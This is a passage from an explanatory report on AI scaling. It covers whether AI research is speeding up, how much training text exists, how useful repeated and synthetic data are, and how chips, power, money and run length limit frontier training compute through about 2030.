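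Larger models may also explain part of the apparent speedup. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models with different trend lines. The chart uses a version of ECI that includes unreleased models. The data fitted quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than its previous largest, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR's assessment had rejected a jump with no change in slope, but dprkay's version combines a jump with a steeper slope. If this is right, part of what looks like faster research was a single increase in scale, which brought the same kind of gain as GPT-3 and GPT-4. With so few models, several explanations fit the data about equally well.

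Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes more of the change to AI's help with research, and accepts that this help had roughly doubled the speed of progress. Davidson still attributes some of the change to reinforcement learning, which produced more progress from the same amount of research. The distinction matters for forecasting because gains from adopting reinforcement learning may fade as companies use up the easy improvements, whereas AI that speeds up research could keep doing so as it gets better.

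None of this explains why the steep fall in OpenAI's loss did not show up in capability scores. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a capability review from METR, used METR's own index, the MCI, alongside the time horizon. Neither ECI nor the MCI shows a break matching the February 2026 break in loss. Techkoll reports that Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich, also of METR, offered a possible reason in a research note on December 5. They expected a matching break because loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence.

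They hypothesize that models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before answering. Benchmarks in ECI and the MCI let models write at length, so either kind of improvement raises the scores. The balance between the two has shifted over time at OpenAI. If scores rose by 16 points a year, for example, 14 of those points might come from better use of long reasoning and 2 from better pretraining in 2025. In 2026, 4 might come from reasoning and 12 from pretraining. The trend in loss would then break sharply, while ECI would continue in a straight line.

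The hypothesis requires a coincidence, because progress in reasoning has to slow just as pretraining speeds up, and by about the same number of points. This would be less of a coincidence if a company had a fixed number of researchers and chips and moved them from reasoning to pretraining. METR labels the note as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports. An index built from benchmarks on which the best models already score near the maximum could also miss a real acceleration, and Kinniment and colleagues found that the relevant abilities were becoming harder to measure.

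Researchers could test METR's explanation by holding every model to the same short answer limit. If it is right, the models of 2024 and 2025 should then show less of the improvement that came with reasoning, and the break of early 2026 should appear in the scores. Scores on WeirdML, which allows models five attempts and no tools, did not start rising faster when reasoning models arrived, which is weak evidence for the first prediction.

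## What could stop the growth of training runs?

A larger training run needs more text, chips, electricity and money, and it has to finish before its methods go out of date. A shortage of text probably won't stop growth on its own, because developers can reuse text or generate more. Chip production and power supply leave room for much larger runs by 2030. Cost is more likely to slow growth.

### How much text is there?

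Developers pretrain language models mostly on public text that people wrote. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, later updated with figures for 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated how much of it exists. They put Google's index at about 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. Their full calculation, which allows for uncertainty in each figure, gives a median of 510 trillion and a 95 percent interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the public archive behind most open datasets, has about 130 trillion tokens.

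Villalobos and colleagues think that only 10 to 40 percent of web text, after removing duplicates, is good enough for training. Training on that text several times has the same effect as having three to five times as much of it. With both adjustments, the effective stock is around 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets held about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and dataset size had been growing 2.4× a year. If that growth continued, developers would first use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. A compute-optimal run on that much text would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Overtraining by a factor of five would bring the date forward by a year.

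*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier estimate from the same group that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. It did not run out by then, partly because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be at least as good for training as books and other curated sources.

The newer forecast is hard to check because the leading companies don't publish the size of their datasets, but training compute gives a rough idea. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used about 10²⁶ FLOP or less. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size processes 18 trillion tokens. At 210 tokens per parameter, the median for open models with 10 to 100 billion parameters, it processes 59 trillion. At 1,640 per active parameter, the median for open mixture-of-experts models, it processes 165 trillion, which is more than all of Common Crawl. Depending on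 how heavily they overtrain, developers may be using a small part of the stock or may already be repeating the best of it. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) write in *q0* that training on repeated text is becoming standard.

Other sources of data could briefly postpone the shortage. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, which would delay it by a year and a half. Using private messages would violate people's privacy, and no single company has access to all of them. According to Epoch AI's August 2024 analysis, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, images and video might add the equivalent of 400 trillion tokens. That figure is based on 22 text tokens per image or second of video, but plausible values range from 2 to 290. It is also unclear how much a model learns about language from pictures.

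### Repeating the same text

Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters, to find out how useful repeated text is for training. They trained one 8.7-billion-parameter model on 178 billion different tokens and another on four passes through 44 billion tokens. The second model's loss was only 0.5 percent higher.

They fitted a formula in which each further pass is worth less than the one before:

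D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. R* determines how quickly repeated passes lose value, and was estimated at about 15.

| Total passes | Worth in fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × U |
| 4 | 3.7 × U |
| 16 | 10.5 × U |
| 40 | 14.9 × U |
| no limit | 16 × U |

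Repetition therefore stretches a dataset nearly fourfold with little harm to performance, but further passes bring smaller and smaller gains. The later rows of the table overstate those gains, because a model that sees the same text too often overfits, meaning it memorizes the text and gets worse at predicting anything else. The formula can't describe this because its D′ never falls, and it badly underestimated the loss of models trained for 44 passes.

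Four passes isn't a fixed limit either. In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan and colleagues (2026) showed that how many passes can be made over a dataset without much loss depends on its size and content. Their theory covers a much simpler kind of model, but they also tested the result on language models. Repeating some parts of a dataset more than others is riskier. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) found that repeating a medium-sized part many times does more harm than repeating a large part a few times or a small part many times.

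### Larger models and ensembles

Epoch AI's growth rates imply that compute will become plentiful relative to text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked what a developer should do with a fixed amount of text and no limit on compute. They trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on a fixed set of 200 million tokens.

With ordinary methods, adding passes over the data or adding parameters eventually raised the loss. Much stronger weight decay fixed this. Weight decay is a standard technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each update, which makes memorization harder. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this stronger weight decay, loss fell steadily as models grew, even at 140 times the size the 20-to-1 rule recommends.

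Averaging the predictions of a group of separately trained models, called an ensemble, helped further. Each model picks up somewhat different patterns from the same text, so together they predict better than any one of them.

| Method, using 200 million tokens | Loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, best settings | 3.75 | measured |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | extrapolated |
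| Eight models of 300 million parameters | 3.32 | measured |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | extrapolated |

Ordinary training would need an estimated 5.17 times as much text to reach the last figure, based on fitting curves to the limits of other curves. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched ordinary training on 3.75 times as much text.

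Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every model in it has to process each token. Kim and colleagues avoided this by having their eight-model ensemble write text, then training a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original data. That model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage.

They also tried ensembles on a practical task, giving a 3-billion-parameter Llama model extra training in mathematics. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent across three tests, compared with 39.2 percent for one model trained on all 73 billion tokens available. But this comparison overstates the ensemble's advantage, because the model trained on 73 billion tokens used older settings. Even without ensembling, better settings and repeating the data had raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 35.8 percent.

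The research company Q Labs has taken the idea furthest. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, summarize a paper that extends the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ · (N/U^γ)^κ − F(1 − 1/M)^μ / (N^ν U^ε R^ρ)

R is the total number of passes, including the first, and M is the number of models in the ensemble. The first three terms are the familiar ones for irreducible loss, model size and tokens processed. The fourth is a penalty for overfitting, which is zero for a single pass and grows with more passes and larger models. The last is the gain from ensembling, which is zero for one model and rises towards a limit as M grows.

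Under the Chinchilla rule, the best model size for 5 trillion tokens is 250 billion parameters, whatever the compute budget. The new formula's best size keeps growing with compute, reaching nearly 2 quadrillion parameters at 10²⁹ FLOP, about 7,000 times as many. This total counts all the models in the ensemble, some of which are snapshots saved at different points in one training run and so require no extra training.

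This contradicts Muennighoff and colleagues, who advised spending extra compute more on passes over the data than on parameters. Weight decay probably explains the difference. Muennighoff and colleagues used standard settings, under which large models overfit quickly, while Vegesna and colleagues increased weight decay along with model size and the number of passes.

The new advice rests on very small experiments. Kim and colleagues used at most 1.6 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of what the largest Llama 3 was trained on. Vegesna and colleagues found that their rule for training settings still worked at 16 times the compute used to fit it, but the fits they illustrate used 50 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth of 5 trillion. Other work on the subject is no larger. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) used models of 11 to 170 million parameters and at most 100 million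 tokens. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) predicts that an ensemble will beat a single larger model beyond some scale, provided the fitted laws still hold there. These small experiments are good evidence that ordinary training wastes scarce text, but weak evidence for any particular model size at the frontier.

### Text written by models

Developers could also train on synthetic data, which is text generated by models. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, so supply is ample. But the text may not be useful for training, because a model trained repeatedly on model output can lose the rarer features of human writing and become increasingly uniform. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) adds that nobody can reliably check the quality of generated text on open-ended subjects.

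Synthetic data works best where a program can check it. AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system, learned to solve geometry problems entirely from generated examples. Mixing in human text also helps. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on that text and the original data together. The new model had a clearly lower loss than the first.

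Models can also rewrite existing text instead of generating new text. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models on text they had filtered or rewritten in different ways. They found that the best method depended on the scale of training, so one that works for small models may not work for large ones.

Epoch AI estimated that generating a full training set of good synthetic data might take about as much compute as training on it. A developer would then have half its compute left for training, which would set it back about five months at the recent rate of growth.

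### Chips and power

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Largest run (FLOP) | Supply assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 1 to 5 gigawatts |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 to 45 gigawatts |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens |
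| Communication delays | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | chips and networks of 2024 |

Taking the constraints together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. Such a run would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's. Epoch AI expected developers to run short of power first and chips second.

Chip supply has since grown about as fast as the analysis assumed. It allowed for 30 to 100 percent more chips each year, each about 44 percent faster, so total computing power would grow 1.9× to 2.9× a year. Epoch AI now estimates that it has grown 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the evidence isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

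A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take nearly 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer can get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to reach about 100 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total sales at over 15 million, a figure that The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates to January 2026. If the total grew 2.5× a year, it would pass 100 million in early 2028.

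Individual data centers are growing quickly too. The largest known one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Using all of it for nine months, at 40 percent of the chips' peak speed at standard precision, would allow a training run of about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 28 times as large as Grok 4's, which is still the largest on record. In practice, three companies share the site, and they also need chips for experiments and for serving users. Even so, a lack of hardware doesn't explain why no run larger than Grok 4's has become public.

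Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Known plans imply a slower doubling time of 11 months, with Meta's Hyperion site due to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. At that rate, one site would reach 20 million in early 2030. Companies may not yet have announced all the sites they will open in 2028, so growth could be faster.

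Power worried Epoch AI more than any other constraint. Its estimate started from the largest Llama 3 model, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Those chips drew 27 megawatts, or 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment. A run 5,000 times as large would need only about 200 times the power, or 6 gigawatts, because chips should be 4 times as efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic should save another factor of 2, and training might last 3 times as long.

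The largest AI data centers are now approaching 1 gigawatt of power. Epoch AI warned in 2024 that connecting a new power station to the American grid took five years on average and building transmission lines took about ten. Developers have so far moved faster than those delays suggest, building gigawatt-scale sites in about two years. They can also divide a run among several sites, as Google reportedly did for Gemini Ultra. The power stations are affordable, since Epoch AI expected power to add about 40 percent to the cost of the chips by 2030.

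### Money

Training cost is rising by 3.5× a year. At that rate, it would grow from $500 million for Grok 4 in July 2025 to $21 billion in mid-2028 and about $260 billion in mid-2030. The 2028 figure looks affordable. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page puts Anthropic's computing bill at close to $10 billion for July to September 2026, and the company's annual spending is growing fourfold each year. The 2030 figure is several times what any AI developer spends on compute today.

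The leading developers can increase their compute faster than the chip supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their compute grew 5× a year while the world's grew 2.5×, their share would double every year and reach 100 percent after about two years.

After that, the whole industry would have to build faster. Epoch AI estimates that AI investment is already nearly $1 trillion a year. Because computing power per dollar improves by 1.49× a year, spending would have to grow about 1.7× a year for new capacity to grow 2.5× a year, and about 3.4× a year for it to grow 5×. After three years, annual investment would reach $4.7 trillion in the first case and $38 trillion in the second, compared with the roughly $60 trillion a year the world spends on wages.

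Even the slower path depends on investors. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reports that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow or draw on savings to keep building. The argument for continuing is that AI able to do a large share of human work could earn back trillions. Epoch AI's 2025 study *AI in 2030* considered growth to 2030 feasible on every trend it examined, but listed a loss of investor confidence among the most credible reasons for a slowdown, along with tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy.

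### How long can a run last?

Developers have also scaled up by training for longer, and that can't continue indefinitely. A developer that wants the best possible model by a certain date can start immediately with today's chips and methods, or wait and use better ones for a shorter time. If chips and methods together improve by a factor G each year, a run of T years ending on that date has effective compute proportional to

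T · G^(−T)

which is largest when T = 1 / ln G. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve 3× a year and chips 1.35×. That makes G about 4.05 and the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. With uncertainty in the rates, the range is 6 to 14 months.

The length of frontier training runs has been growing by 1.4× a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach the limit around May 2027. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then drop from 5× to about 3.6× a year. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, though that would make the cost problem worse.

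The longest training run worth doing gets shorter when research speeds up. If AI assistance raised the improvement in methods from 3× to 9× a year, that limit would fall to under five months. Rapid progress in methods could therefore lead to smaller training runs, because a long run would be out of date before it finished.

A second time limit comes from moving data between chips. Each batch of text passes through the model's layers in order, and every step adds a short delay while chips exchange results. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size they stop helping much. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) estimates that with 2024 technology, chips would spend more of their time waiting in runs above 10²⁸ FLOP, and that runs above 10³¹ would be impossible. The lower threshold is 20 times Grok 4's compute, so developers could reach it within two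 years at the usual rate of growth. Better networks would raise that threshold. Ensembles would largely avoid the limit, since their members train separately.

### What a slowdown would do to loss

Suppose growth in training compute fell from 5× a year to 2.5×, the rate at which new chip capacity is growing. Over three years, compute would grow about 16-fold instead of 125-fold. The table gives the resulting fall in loss, with and without better methods, if loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training compute, as in Kaplan and colleagues' law.

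| Compute growth per year | Improvement in methods per year | Effective compute after three years | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | none | 125× | 21% |
| 2.5× | none | 16× | 13% |
| 1.5× | none | 3.4× | 6% |
| 5× | 3× | 3,375× | 33% |
| 2.5× | 3× | 422× | 26% |
| none | 3× | 27× | 15% |

Halving the yearly growth factor of training runs removes more than a third of the improvement if methods don't improve, but only about a fifth if they keep improving at 3× a year. That rate might not last, because some methods gain their advantage from scale and researchers need compute to find new ones. Without better methods, growth of 2.5× a year would take 5.3 years to achieve what growth of 5× a year would achieve in three.

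The 1.5× row is close to a scenario in the essay *Slowdown After 2028*, which argues that compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, just as natural text runs out. If the slowdown is measured on a logarithmic scale, compute would grow about 1.5× to 1.7× a year, roughly what better chips would provide if budgets stopped growing. The essay concludes that as much progress as in the six years after ChatGPT's release could then take 20 to 25 years.

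All of these percentages depend on a scaling law with no irreducible loss. The corrected Chinchilla formula has an irreducible loss of 1.82 and predicts a loss of 1.87 for a compute-optimal model of Grok 4's scale. From there, 125 times the compute lowers the loss by 1.4 percent, and 16 times lowers it by 1.0 percent. The choice of formula therefore affects the result far more than the rate of growth does. Neither formula can be trusted this far beyond its data, since the models behind the Chinchilla formula were trained on at most 500 billion tokens and a run of this size would use about 40 trillion.
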